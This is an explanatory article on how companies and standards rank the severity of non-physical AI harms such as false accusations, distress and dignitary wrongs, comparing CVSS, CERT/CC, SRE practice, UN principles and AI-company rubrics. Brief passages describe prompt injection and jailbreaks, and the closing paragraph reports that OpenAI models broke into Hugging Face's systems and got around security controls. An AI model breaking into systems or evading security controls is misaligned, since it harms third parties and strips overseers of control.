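# How companies rank the severity of non-physical harms from AI incidents

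## What are non-physical harms, and what does a severity rating decide?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone, whether through a fault, misuse or ordinary operation. For example, a driverless car hits a pedestrian, or a search engine's AI summary calls an innocent man a criminal. Companies that build and run these systems rank incidents by severity, or how bad the harm is, usually on a scale of three to five levels. Staff pick the level using a severity rubric, a table of the facts that place an incident at each level. Most AI companies do not publish their internal rubrics, so outsiders know the general practice better than they know any one company's version.

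An incident's severity level determines who gets called at night, how fast engineers must fix the fault, and whether anyone outside the company hears about it. Deaths and broken bones are fairly easy to assign to a level. Non-physical harms include financial loss, which can be measured in money, and damage to a person's reputation, mental health or dignity, or to the standing of a social group. These other harms have no such unit and are harder to rank, and it is disputed whether companies rate them too low.

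### Reputation, mind, dignity and group

Bodily injury is a small part of what people report about AI. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into nine types, only one of which is physical. It draws on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of cases. A harm taxonomy like this one defines kinds of harm but doesn't rate how severe each case is.

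Reputational harm is damage to the standing of a person or group outside the company. People can lose business, jobs and companionship as a result, according to *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022), a survey of the injuries behind American privacy cases. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that MacIsaac, a fiddler, sought $1.5 million from Google over an AI-generated search summary. He alleged that the summary falsely described him as having been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online, and as being on the national sex offender registry. He dropped the suit in July 2026, about five months after filing it.

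Psychological harm is distress, dependence, delusion or mental illness that an incident causes or worsens. Citron and Solove divide its milder forms into emotional distress, which is painful feeling, and disturbance, which is the loss of peace and quiet. Abercrombie and colleagues give the AI example of teenagers' addiction to social media feeds whose algorithms compete for their attention, and they cite press coverage of a British teenager's death. Their taxonomy classifies suicide as physical harm. That choice is defensible, but it means that months of worsening mental illness count as psychological harm and the case is classified as physical only when someone dies, a side effect that any severity scale could share.

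Dignitary harm is the wrong of treating someone as less than a person of equal worth, for example by degrading or sexualising them, whether or not it distresses them. In December 2025 the company then called xAI let all users of its chatbot, Grok, generate and edit images. By January people were using it to make realistic fake sexualised pictures of others. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported in November that Virginia and Oregon had sued the companies behind Grok, alleging that they deliberately left out safeguards. The developer, now named SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. No court has yet tested the allegations.

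Group-targeted harm falls on people because they belong to a group, and it includes slurs, stereotypes and worse treatment. Researchers on fairness in machine learning divide it into representational harm, which comes from how a system depicts a group, and allocational harm, which comes from what a system gives or denies the group's members, such as a job, a loan or a flat. Citron and Solove make much the same distinction without using those terms, listing lost chances at work, insurance and housing alongside the stigma and shame that discrimination causes. They cite a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then scrapped because it did not rate candidates for software jobs in a gender-neutral way. Any woman it marked down could have suffered an allocational harm. The Grok pictures, which Virginia's attorney general described as "primarily of women", are an example of representational harm.

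Allocational harm can go unreported, even though it seems the easier of the two to rate because rejected applicants can be counted. Citron and Solove write that applicants usually cannot find out what a hiring service relied on when it scored them. People who do not know they lost something do not file complaints, so a company that finds incidents through complaints will rarely learn of these cases.

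### Where dignitary harm comes from

The idea of a dignitary harm comes from tort law, which lets one private party sue another for a wrong. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel*, a 1960s Texas case, a white maître d' snatched a plate from a Black patron's hand while ejecting him from the restaurant because of his race. The patron was not physically injured, but the court upheld the jury's verdict for him because battery law protects people from indignity as well as physical harm. Gregory Keating, reviewing this area of law for Jotwell in 2018, argues that the gesture was offensive because it expressed contempt and a claim to superior racial status.

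Citron and Solove do not include a "dignitary" category among their seven types of privacy harm, but they collect the rules courts apply to wrongs that cause no medical or financial costs. In defamation cases, courts have long presumed damage from certain falsehoods, such as the claim that someone has a sexually transmitted disease, without requiring proof of loss. A plaintiff who must prove loss but cannot may still win nominal damages, typically one dollar. In the privacy torts, which grew out of an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, distress alone is enough to recover damages.

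In awarding one dollar, the court finds separately that the defendant wronged the plaintiff and that the measurable loss was close to nothing. A severity scale that records only the size of the harm leaves out the first finding, so it will tend to rank a wrong without measurable loss at the bottom.

The law does not give companies a clear model to copy, though. The US Supreme Court held in 2012, in *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper*, that emotional distress alone does not count as "actual damages" under the federal Privacy Act, and contract claims generally fail without economic loss. Scholars also disagree about what the dignitary torts protect. Sugarman and Boucher (2019), in *Re-Imagining the Dignitary Torts*, describe the injury as the emotional distress of having one's dignity attacked, which would make dignitary harm a kind of psychological harm. But that view leaves out victims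 who never find out. If a man makes a fake nude of his neighbour and keeps it on his phone, she feels no distress, yet most people would still say that he wronged her. Abraham and White (2019), in *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts*, argue that courts have protected dignity for generations but hardly analysed it. Taxonomists have not settled the matter either. Abercrombie and colleagues put "dehumanisation" under psychological harm and "dignity loss" under human rights.

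Dignitary and group-targeted harm overlap, as the *Fisher* case suggests. *A Missing Piece of the Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (2019) traces how some dignitary wrongs moved from tort law into public accommodations statutes, which ban discrimination in places such as hotels and restaurants. Citron and Solove find the overlap in the experience of discrimination, through which people learn that others see them as "less than human, as not worthy of respect".

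One incident can easily cause all four harms. Suppose a stranger uses Grok to turn a photograph of a woman into a picture of her undressed. The picture degrades her as soon as it exists. If she sees it, she may be frightened or ashamed for months. If her colleagues see it and think it's real, her standing suffers. And if the people in such pictures are mostly women, each new picture adds to a pattern that singles out women as a group. Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators record every harm they find in an incident. A company's severity rating is normally a single level, so someone has to decide how to reflect all four harms in it.

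### Whose reputation?

Company documents use "reputational" for both the damage to MacIsaac's name and the embarrassment to Google when newspapers write about it. Only damage to someone outside the company is reputational harm in the sense defined above.

Businesses as well as people can suffer reputational harm, as long as they are outside the company whose AI caused it. For example, a Munich court found that Google's AI summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, as Jacqueline So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Google contests the ruling.

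Even careful work uses both meanings. Abercrombie and colleagues define reputational harm as damage to an "individual, group or organisation", but also say in the same paper that developers avoid disclosing incidents because they fear damage to their own reputations. The Open University's *Privacy Harms*, a course page based on Citron and Solove's typology, handles this better. It adds a separate category called "harm to the business", because the original list covered only individuals.

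If a rubric reserves a high level for "serious reputational impact" and staff misread that as bad press, they will rate a false accusation against a well-known musician high and the same accusation against a school caretaker low, although the caretaker may be less able to repair his reputation. They could also rate a silly but harmless chatbot answer above both because it spread widely online.

### From complaint to postmortem

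An imaginary company rates severity on four levels, from 1 for slight to 4 for grave, though many real companies use 1 for the worst. Its process is the usual one in software operations. A man reports through a feedback form that the company's AI summary calls him a convicted sex offender.

The man's complaint has no severity level until someone reads it, whereas an automatic alarm about a crashed server would probably arrive with a provisional one. The staff member on duty reads the complaint during triage, the first sorting, which sets the incident's severity, owner and deadline. Severity is rated against a rubric, so the same facts can get different levels depending on which rows the rubric has. The complaint is a 1 if the nearest row is "incorrect output", but it may be a 3 if there is a row for false accusations of crime.

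The level then determines how the company responds. At level 3 or 4, the company calls engineers at once, puts one person in charge and tells senior managers. Passing an incident upwards because it has crossed a set threshold is called escalation. At level 1, the complaint joins a queue of bugs, and somebody may block the offending summary next week. A high level also triggers a postmortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what will change. Without one, nobody has to ask why the system merged this man with a criminal of the same name, or how many other people it has done this to. The level can also affect whether the company tells a regulator or the public. Legal reporting duties have their own thresholds, but the lawyers who apply them will probably look first at the incidents rated most severe during triage.

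Most processes let staff correct an early mistake by re-rating an incident when new facts arrive. But new facts arrive mostly for incidents that somebody is investigating. A case that starts at level 1 gets little investigation, so its rating is less likely to rise.

### Severity, likelihood and priority

Severity is different from likelihood, which is how probable a harm is, and from priority, which is how soon the company should act. The false summary might take one minute to block, so it makes sense to block it before starting on a more severe fault that needs a month's work. It then has a high priority, but its severity hasn't changed. A severe harm that is already over may have a low priority because engineers have nothing urgent to do.

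Likelihood is harder to separate from severity, because after an incident some of the harm may still be to come. Abercrombie and colleagues have annotators mark each harm as "actual" or "potential" for this reason. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case Citron and Solove discuss. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people in its files as potential terrorists. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had been sent to businesses had suffered a concrete harm. Citron and Solove think this absurd, and compare it to saying that a cancer does no harm until it spreads. A triage team with the same facts would have to choose between rating the incident for 1,853 people and rating it for all 8,185, with a note on how likely the other 6,332 were to suffer.

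### Why the levels do not add up

Severity levels form an ordinal scale. Level 3 is worse than level 2, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, and the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 3 to 4. The levels therefore can't be added, even though adding is the obvious way to rate an incident that causes several harms.

Adding severity levels can change which incident looks worse depending on the numbers used to label them. On a scale from 1 to 4, an incident A with two harms at level 2 and an incident B with one harm at level 4 both total 4, so they look equally bad. Relabeling the levels 1, 2, 5 and 20 keeps their order, and so all the information in the scale, but A now totals 4 and B totals 20. With the labels 1, 8, 9 and 10, which also keep the order, A totals 16 and B totals 10, so B looks less bad than A. Averaging levels has the same problem, as does the common practice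 of multiplying a severity level by a likelihood level to get a risk score.

A company can avoid the problem by rating the whole incident at the level of its worst single harm, which uses only the order of the levels. Additional harms then do not change the rating. If the woman in the Grok example suffers a dignitary, a psychological and a reputational harm, each at level 2, her case is rated 2, the same as if she had suffered only one of them. The rule is therefore likely to give low ratings to non-physical harms that occur together.

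### What "understated" would mean

A low severity rating for a non-physical harm can be correct. Citron and Solove want courts to take privacy harms more seriously, but they accept that the effects on each person are often small, such as frustration, anxiety or inconvenience. Anyone who claims that current scales understate non-physical harm therefore needs a standard to compare those scales against, and there are at least four candidates.

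- **The scale's own logic.** If a company says it ranks incidents by how badly they hurt people, and its rubric puts a sprained wrist above a false accusation that ends a career, the rubric fails on its own terms. Checking this requires seeing the rubric. It also requires telling a low rating from a missing row, since a scale that never mentions dignity has not judged it to be minor.
- **The judgement of those affected.** *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) collected people's own accounts of privacy incidents, and they described harms that Citron and Solove's typology had missed, among them a loss of psychological safety. Victims know things that raters do not, although they have no particular reason to rank their own case consistently against a stranger's.
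- **The law.** Courts have put a price on humiliation and lost reputation for a long time. The answer depends heavily on which branch of law one picks, as the gap between defamation and the Privacy Act shows.
- **Practice in other fields.** Medicine, insurance and employment disputes all involve grading distress or degradation, with varying success.

These standards can give different results for the same event. Under *Cooper*, a man whose records a federal agency wrongly disclosed gets no compensation for distress alone, even if he would rather have broken an arm than had the records disclosed.

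## Why do company severity scales start from injury, outage and data loss?

Long before chatbots existed, car makers graded the severity of injuries, security teams graded software flaws, and operations staff graded outages. AI companies rarely explain where their rubrics came from, but they took terms like "levels", "triage" and "postmortems" from these older practices, and probably their ideas about what counts as harm too.

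### Product safety

*Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is the current edition of a joint guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for committees that write safety standards. Its definition of harm covers injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment. It leaves severity levels to the standards for particular products.

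In the first edition, ISO/IEC defined harm more narrowly, as "physical injury and/or damage to health or property". The 1999 definition, which remains in IEC's online dictionary as Electropedia's *harm* (2013), still began with "physical injury". The 2014 edition dropped "physical". That could matter for psychological harm, but the foreword doesn't list the change among the main ones, so the committee may have meant little by it. Depression arguably counted as damage to health all along, but humiliation that makes nobody ill is hard to fit into any of the three versions. A companion guide on child safety, also by ISO/IEC (2014), covers only bodily harm and expressly excludes psychological harm such as intimidation.

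Engineers look for severity levels in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that keep machinery safe. The standard limits harm to physical injury and damage to people's health, a definition that Ladkin (2008) quotes and criticises in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*. IEC (1997) gave two example scales in its annexes. One has four categories: catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible. A critical consequence could be a single death, several severe injuries or severe occupational illness. The other scale runs from minor injury to "very many people killed". IEC noted that it had developed this second scale for injury and death, and that environmental or material damage would need other scales. IEC (2016), a related standard for process industries such as chemicals, has separate methods for environmental damage and for loss of assets.

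Engineers use these scales before anything has gone wrong, to decide how reliable a brake or a shut-off valve must be. To do this, engineers combine the category of consequence with how often they expect it to happen. In IEC's example table, a critical consequence is intolerable if it is frequent or probable, while a negligible one is never intolerable, however often it happens.

ISO 26262, the version for road vehicles, has four severity classes. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* defines S0 as no injuries, S1 as light to moderate injuries, and S2 as severe injuries that the victim will probably survive. S3 covers injuries that the victim may not survive and, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, fatal ones. The consultancy Kugler Maag traces the classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which trauma specialists use to grade wounds. If a driver's steering locks on a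 motorway and they stop unhurt but are too afraid to drive again, the outcome is S0.

This focus on the body also excludes some expensive physical losses. Ladkin gives the example of an Airbus A340 that landed hard at Quito in 2007, overran the runway and was scrapped. No one aboard was harmed, so there was no "hazardous event" under the definitions in IEC 61508, although it would count as an accident under US aviation rules. Safety engineers can define harm more widely. *Definitions*, a chapter of a safety-engineering text, includes injury, property damage, pollution and "any other loss of worth" that regulators or stakeholders consider harmful.

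### Computer security

Security teams rate vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The best-known scale is the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), or CVSS, from FIRST, a non-profit that supports teams who respond to security incidents. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, and a score of 9.0 or higher is "Critical".

CVSS measures harm to a system as a loss of confidentiality (an attacker reads data), integrity (the attacker alters it) or availability (the attacker stops the system working). An analyst rates each loss as High, Low or None. Confidentiality is High, for example, if the attacker gets everything, or something limited but serious such as an administrator's password. FIRST puts the number of customers affected, the money lost and any reputational damage outside the scope of CVSS, and leaves companies to weigh them separately.

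CVSS considers harm to people in two secondary ways. First, an organisation using the affected software can adjust the score according to how badly a loss would affect it or "individuals associated with the organization", such as employees and customers. The default assumes the worst, so this adjustment can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Second, FIRST added Safety in version 4.0. SecurityWeek quotes FIRST as saying that this addition extends CVSS to industrial equipment and connected devices, where a software flaw can move machinery.

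Safety covers only bodily injury. FIRST applies it when an attack could "predictably" injure someone, and takes its categories from IEC 61508: minor injuries, major injuries, one death, several deaths. CERT/CC's page on the metric, *Safety*, describes it more broadly as the potential for "harm to humans or the environment", but uses the same categories. Software suppliers may attach a Safety value to a flaw as a note, which never changes the score. An organisation using the software can apply Safety as the highest value, above High, for integrity and availability but not for confidentiality. An analyst therefore cannot use it to raise the score of a flaw that exposes the address of a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband, even though the leak could get her killed.

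CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, grades distress in its *Safety Impact* scale, which treats emotional and psychological well-being as part of safety. The scale is part of an alternative to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its four levels take their names from the safety standard IEC 61508, and when there are several types of harm, the most severe one determines the level.

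| Level | Physical harm | Psychological harm | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | Several people need counselling or therapy | Several people suffer losses they cannot easily absorb |
| Marginal | Major injuries to one or more people | Whole populations need counselling or therapy | Several people probably go bankrupt |
| Critical | A death | N/A | Elections or the financial system become unstable |
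| Catastrophic | Several deaths | N/A | Elections or the financial system collapse |

CERT/CC's scale ranks major injuries to one person level with an entire population needing therapy. Version 1 rated harm that left several people needing therapy as "minor", the second of five levels. When CERT/CC moved to four levels, it kept the wording but changed the label to "negligible". A suicide could presumably still reach "critical" as a death, just as Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy counts it as physical harm. CERT/CC concedes that weighing fine differences between types of well-being is "probably not possible", and offers its entries as suggestions.

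Large software companies also have their own tables. The one Microsoft uses for Windows has four levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. A flaw that lets an anonymous stranger run code on a server is Critical. Covert collection of personal data is Important, and the examples put email addresses and credit card details in the same row. The row does not depend on what happens to the people whose data it is. (Microsoft has a separate rubric for flaws in AI systems.)

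### Service reliability

Engineers who keep websites and apps running rank incidents by "SEV" (severity) level, and SEV 1 is usually the worst. In the incident management handbook of Atlassian, which sells project management software, a SEV 1 is an incident such as a service going down for all customers, a breach of confidentiality or privacy, or a loss of customer data. An outage for only some customers is a SEV 2, and a minor inconvenience with a workaround is a SEV 3. Other companies set thresholds for the share of users affected, how long the fault lasts or how much revenue it costs.

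Harm here means that customers cannot use something they expect to, or that the company has lost or exposed their data. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), which shaped practice well beyond Google, recommends a postmortem for downtime past a set threshold and for any data loss. Such a scheme has no separate category for customer distress. Distress may show up indirectly, because upset customers write to support and a spike in complaints can trigger an alarm, but one person's complaint will not produce a spike.

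These scales also count the users affected, which can leave out people an AI system harms, such as someone defamed by a chatbot they have never used.

### Enterprise risk matrices

Boards and risk managers use a grid that plots severity against likelihood. Each severity level has a description for each kind of consequence. A version common in the oil and gas industry covers people, assets, the environment and reputation. Its column for people runs from slight injury to multiple deaths, and its column for reputation from slight local concern to international attention.

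The reputation in that last column is the company's own. A matrix like this can therefore put bad press on the same level as several deaths. That is an odd moral ranking, but it suits the matrix's purpose, which is to show a board what could ruin the business. Humiliating a customer matters in this scheme because of what it costs the company in lawsuits, fines or lost sales, which is nothing if she tells nobody.

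If a company takes the word "reputation" from its risk department's rubric, it will be unclear whether the word means the company's reputation or that of people outside it, unless the company adds a separate row for harm to outsiders.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They are not legally binding, but many large companies have committed to them. A company that follows them looks for the ways its business harms human rights and, if it cannot address every harm at once, starts with the harms that are most severe for the people affected, rather than those most costly to the company.

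Severity has three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character (how far anyone can restore the victims to where they were before). Under the UN human rights office's 2012 interpretive guide, a harm can be severe on one of these alone. Bodily harm has no automatic priority. Deaths still tend to rank near the top because they are grave and irreversible, but a humiliation can rank there by the same test. The rights covered include those in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 17 protects people from unlawful attacks on their "honour and reputation".

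The Principles have no numbered levels, which is a drawback for a triage team. Severity is relative to the other harms the same company has found. This helps a human rights department plan its year, but it doesn't help the engineer on duty decide whether to wake somebody up.

### One false accusation under all five

Suppose a chatbot with 20 million users tells 40 of them, over three weeks, that a named school caretaker was convicted of assaulting a child. He has no criminal record. He hears about the claim from a neighbour and complains. He is ashamed and frightened but not ill, and no journalist has contacted him.

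| Practice | Does the event register? | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | No, unless he falls ill | Equivalent to S0, no injuries |
| Computer security | No, because nobody exploited a flaw | No score |
| Service reliability | As a wrong answer, with the service still running | Lowest SEV level, or an ordinary bug |
| Enterprise risk matrix | As a possible lawsuit or news story | Low until either looks likely |
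| UN Guiding Principles | Yes, as an attack on his honour and reputation | Arguably severe, with no number |

Only the Guiding Principles cover what happened to the caretaker himself. The scope is one man, so the case for "severe" depends on scale and remedy. He could lose his job over an accusation of this kind, and a correction may not reach all 40 people or whomever they told. A company might reasonably answer that 40 readers is a small audience and that it can find and notify them. That would lower the rating, but the harm to him would still be rated.

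Small changes to the facts can greatly change the results under the other four. If an attacker planted the false conviction by tampering with a database that the chatbot reads, there would be a vulnerability to score, and CVSS treats unauthorised changes to data as an integrity loss. The rating would probably be Low, because High requires the attacker to control a great deal of data or seriously damage the system. The harm to the caretaker does not affect the rating. If a security flaw instead exposed his real phone number, with no accusation, the logic of Microsoft's Windows table would make that Important, the second-highest level, even though most people would much rather have strangers learn their phone number than read that they had assaulted a child.

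If the chatbot had gone down for all users for twenty minutes, Atlassian's severity levels would class the outage as a SEV 1. If a newspaper reported the caretaker's story, the risk matrix rating would rise even though the chatbot had done nothing different.

### Does the body come first?

Product safety engineers put physical harm first, but security and reliability scales regularly put non-physical losses at the top. The base CVSS score, which the supplier normally publishes, doesn't include a Safety value and still goes up to 10.0, so a flaw can get the maximum score without physically endangering anyone. The clearest example is CERT/CC's table, which ranks the collapse of an election system with multiple deaths, while the highest level for psychological harm is two levels lower.

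Companies may start from injury, outage and data loss because these losses can be counted. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, a 2018 template for companies writing their own tables, fits this explanation. Its examples of an Important flaw include an attack that takes a web server down "for a minute or longer", and it treats features as common if they reach more than 10 percent of users. Physical injury also fits, since deaths are easy to count and doctors have a scale for wounds.

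Whether a harm can be counted doesn't fully explain where the scales start. CERT/CC's psychological column already depends on roughly how many people need therapy, yet it stops at the second level. And CVSS 4.0 ranks losses that have no natural unit, such as a stolen secret. To build its scores, FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups by severity, and worked out an order from their answers. The same method could in principle rank a false accusation against a broken wrist, if the experts agreed often enough.

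A better explanation may be that these practices favour losses a company can establish without asking the victim. It can find an outage or a stolen file in server logs, and a fracture in a hospital record. Somebody has to talk to the caretaker to learn that he is ashamed, or that parents at his school have stopped speaking to him. This is an inference, because standards bodies seldom explain why they leave things out. A standard's remit also matters. IEC 61508 excluded the scrapped Airbus, despite its well-documented price, because the standard exists to protect people.

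Most of these scales have never covered distress or humiliation. The exception is CERT/CC's, which includes psychological harm but limits how severe it can be rated. An AI company that adopts one of the others will have no category for the caretaker's complaint, and its staff will probably give it the lowest rating.

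## What do AI companies' published rubrics say?

Microsoft is one of the few AI companies to publish a severity rubric written for AI systems. The current version, *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, includes complaints about what a model writes, which most of the older scales do not, but it gives them no severity level.

### Flaws get a level and content does not

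The Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives reports of flaws from outside researchers, rates security flaws in AI systems from Critical down to Low. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. Microsoft rates this flaw Critical if the attacker can take another user's data, or act in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something first, the rating drops to Important. Microsoft also rates a flaw Critical if it lets an attacker build a working replica of a model the company classes as confidential by sending that model enough questions.

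Microsoft has a separate list of eleven categories of harmful content, including hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, offensive language and unfair treatment of demographic groups. It marks these issues as "In Scope or Out of Scope for investigation, without severity ratings". It mainly investigates finished services, not experimental ones. The center cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to other channels.

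The list also includes incitement to violence and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A chatbot that revealed unpublished details of how to make a nerve agent would get no severity level, just like one that produced racial slurs. Microsoft therefore gives severity levels to flaws but not to content, a category that covers most non-physical harms and some of the gravest physical ones.

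One example is the school caretaker whom a chatbot falsely called a convicted criminal. If an attacker uses prompt injection to read his email without him clicking anything, the flaw is Critical. If the attacker uses the same trick to make an assistant repeat the false conviction to other people, no data has leaked, and Microsoft assesses the result as a content issue. If the chatbot made up the conviction itself, it is unclear whether any of the eleven categories fits. The closest is Information Integrity, which covers false content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", but a chatbot that confuses two men with the same name has no such intent. The list has no category for damage to a private person's reputation, though it is not exhaustive, so staff could still take the case.

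### Business harm and personal harm

For several kinds of flaw, Microsoft's severity level depends on the type of data the attacker could reach. The data classes come from Microsoft's rubric for online services, which defines the top class, Highly Confidential, as data whose exposure would cause "significant business harm to the business or its shareholders, partners, or customers". This class includes customer data, payment data and future marketing plans. Customers' privacy therefore gets strong protection, although the class is defined by business harm.

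Real-time location data is two classes lower, in General, which also includes postcodes that do not identify anyone. If a flaw lets strangers read what other users type into a chatbot, and the messages contain only General data, the AI rubric rates the flaw Low, even if a violent man could use the messages to find his ex-wife. Microsoft's staff might well treat a named woman's location as customer data instead, and the company allows exceptions case by case, but none of the definitions is based on what could happen to her.

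Theft of a model can also outrank an invasion of privacy. A flaw that lets an attacker work out a sensitive fact about someone in the training data, such as an illness, is rated Important at most, and one that reveals only that a person's record was in the data is rated Moderate at most. Yet if the data came from an HIV clinic, the mere presence of a person's record would suggest that they have HIV.

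### Why Microsoft left content unrated

Microsoft built the rubric for security engineers, which probably explains much of this. In a forerunner to the rubric, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) drew on research into both malicious and accidental failures of machine learning, but covered only malicious acts that would lead to a security incident or a fix. They classed one example, in which outsiders could build a deepfake generator on a poorly guarded facial recognition service, as abuse to be handled by taking down accounts.

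The Response Center's first version followed in 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* says its purpose was to give outside researchers and the company's engineers a common way to discuss the impact of a flaw. A manipulated answer was out of scope if only the attacker saw it, but rated higher if other users saw it or if somebody used it to make decisions about them.

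That rule makes sense when a man tricks a chatbot into swearing at him, but it works badly when a chatbot encourages a teenager with an eating disorder to eat less, because she is the only person who sees the answer and nobody has attacked the chatbot. Microsoft asked researchers to send out-of-scope reports to the product teams, as they would "other non-security bugs".

The current version at least covers her case, since its self-harm category includes content that encourages behaviour likely to cause "physical or psychological injury". Microsoft doesn't argue at length for leaving such content unrated, but it says that context matters, including how detailed the answer was, whether the information was available elsewhere, and how the user was interacting with the model. It also says that the field is new. It describes the lack of ratings as its position "at this stage" and invites reports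 that could shape later versions, so it may add severity levels later.

### Text, designs and events

Microsoft does grade some of these harms elsewhere, in a filter it sells to developers as part of its Azure cloud service. The filter checks the text going into and out of a model and sorts harmful content into four severity levels. Its self-harm category includes eating disorders as well as suicide. Developers can choose the severity level at which the filter blocks content.

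The filter rates a piece of text without measuring its effect on the reader. A novelist's graphic account of a suicide could get a high rating and hurt nobody. A remark praising weight loss looks harmless, but a girl with anorexia who receives one every evening may be in danger.

Microsoft's guidance on harms modelling is for designers who are still planning a product. They list the ways the product might hurt people, including emotional and psychological injury, and judge how severe, widespread, likely and frequent each harm would be. The ratings therefore measure a design's potential for harm rather than harm that has already occurred.

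An incident rating grades an event after someone has reported it. The other two ratings cannot replace it, but both could help. For example, if the designers of a companion chatbot had rated psychological injury as a severe risk, triage staff would have good reason to examine the first complaint of it closely. Microsoft has not said publicly whether its teams connect the three ratings.

### Google and Red Hat

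Google treats content much as Microsoft does. It now has a bug bounty specifically for AI products, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. The standard top reward is $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The maximum for leaks of sensitive data is $15,000. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, are out of scope. Hallucinations, or made-up answers, are also out of scope, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, so a researcher who reported the caretaker's false conviction would earn nothing.

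Google wants to hear about such problems, but it does not think a bounty is "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asks people to use the reporting tools inside its products. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools also made possible, as well as copyright complaints, which had their own channel.

A bounty is what Google will pay for information about a harm, so it is only rough evidence of how severe Google considers that harm. The company might pay nothing for reports of slurs simply because users send it plenty for free.

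Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, separates security flaws from safety problems most bluntly. It rates a flaw Moderate if attackers could use it to steal other users' data through a model. It uses the term "AI safety" for unexpected model behaviour that does not affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, which it links to harmful content. It does not class such problems as security vulnerabilities, so its severity ratings do not cover them.

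### OpenAI's severe harms

OpenAI has published much about severity, but most of it concerns catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills thousands of people or does them "grave injury", or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company uses the framework to decide what safeguards a model needs, so its levels describe what a model can do. In biology, a model is "High" if it can help a novice create a known biological threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

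Companies can't usefully be compared by the names of their severity levels, because "critical" means different things in different rubrics. At Microsoft it can mean a flaw that exposes a user's email, in CERT/CC's table it means a death, and at OpenAI it can mean a capability that might lead to millions of deaths.

OpenAI says that it set a high threshold for severe harm so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Its definition therefore does not imply that one suicide or one ruined career is minor. But under that definition, widespread humiliation counts as severe only if it leads to deaths, grave injuries or enormous costs. The same is true of mental illness, unless "grave injury" includes it, and OpenAI does not specify whether it does.

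OpenAI's other criteria are also hard for psychological harm to meet. It tracks a capability most closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably fail the last criterion however many people it affected, because it tends to build up over months and people can recover from it.

OpenAI's framework used to track persuasion too. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes this explanation and rejects it, agreeing that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denying that this excuses OpenAI. Under the framework's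 first version, a model was Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model would surely be worth tracking, but the harm would depend on what it convinced people to do, which makes it awkward to fit into a definition based on deaths and financial damage.

These rules may change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

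A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Its threshold is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, since their effect depends on who runs them and who sees them. But much of the grading would then have to happen after release, when people may already have been harmed.

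OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan includes procedures for deciding whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Reports can come from users, support tickets or the press, so a complaint like the caretaker's could enter the process. The plan is probably the closest thing OpenAI has to a rubric for ranking his case, but the company has published only a summary.

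After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI said it was adding severity-based escalation triggers to the plan for behaviour such as getting around security controls. These triggers are based on the model's behaviour rather than the harm to people.

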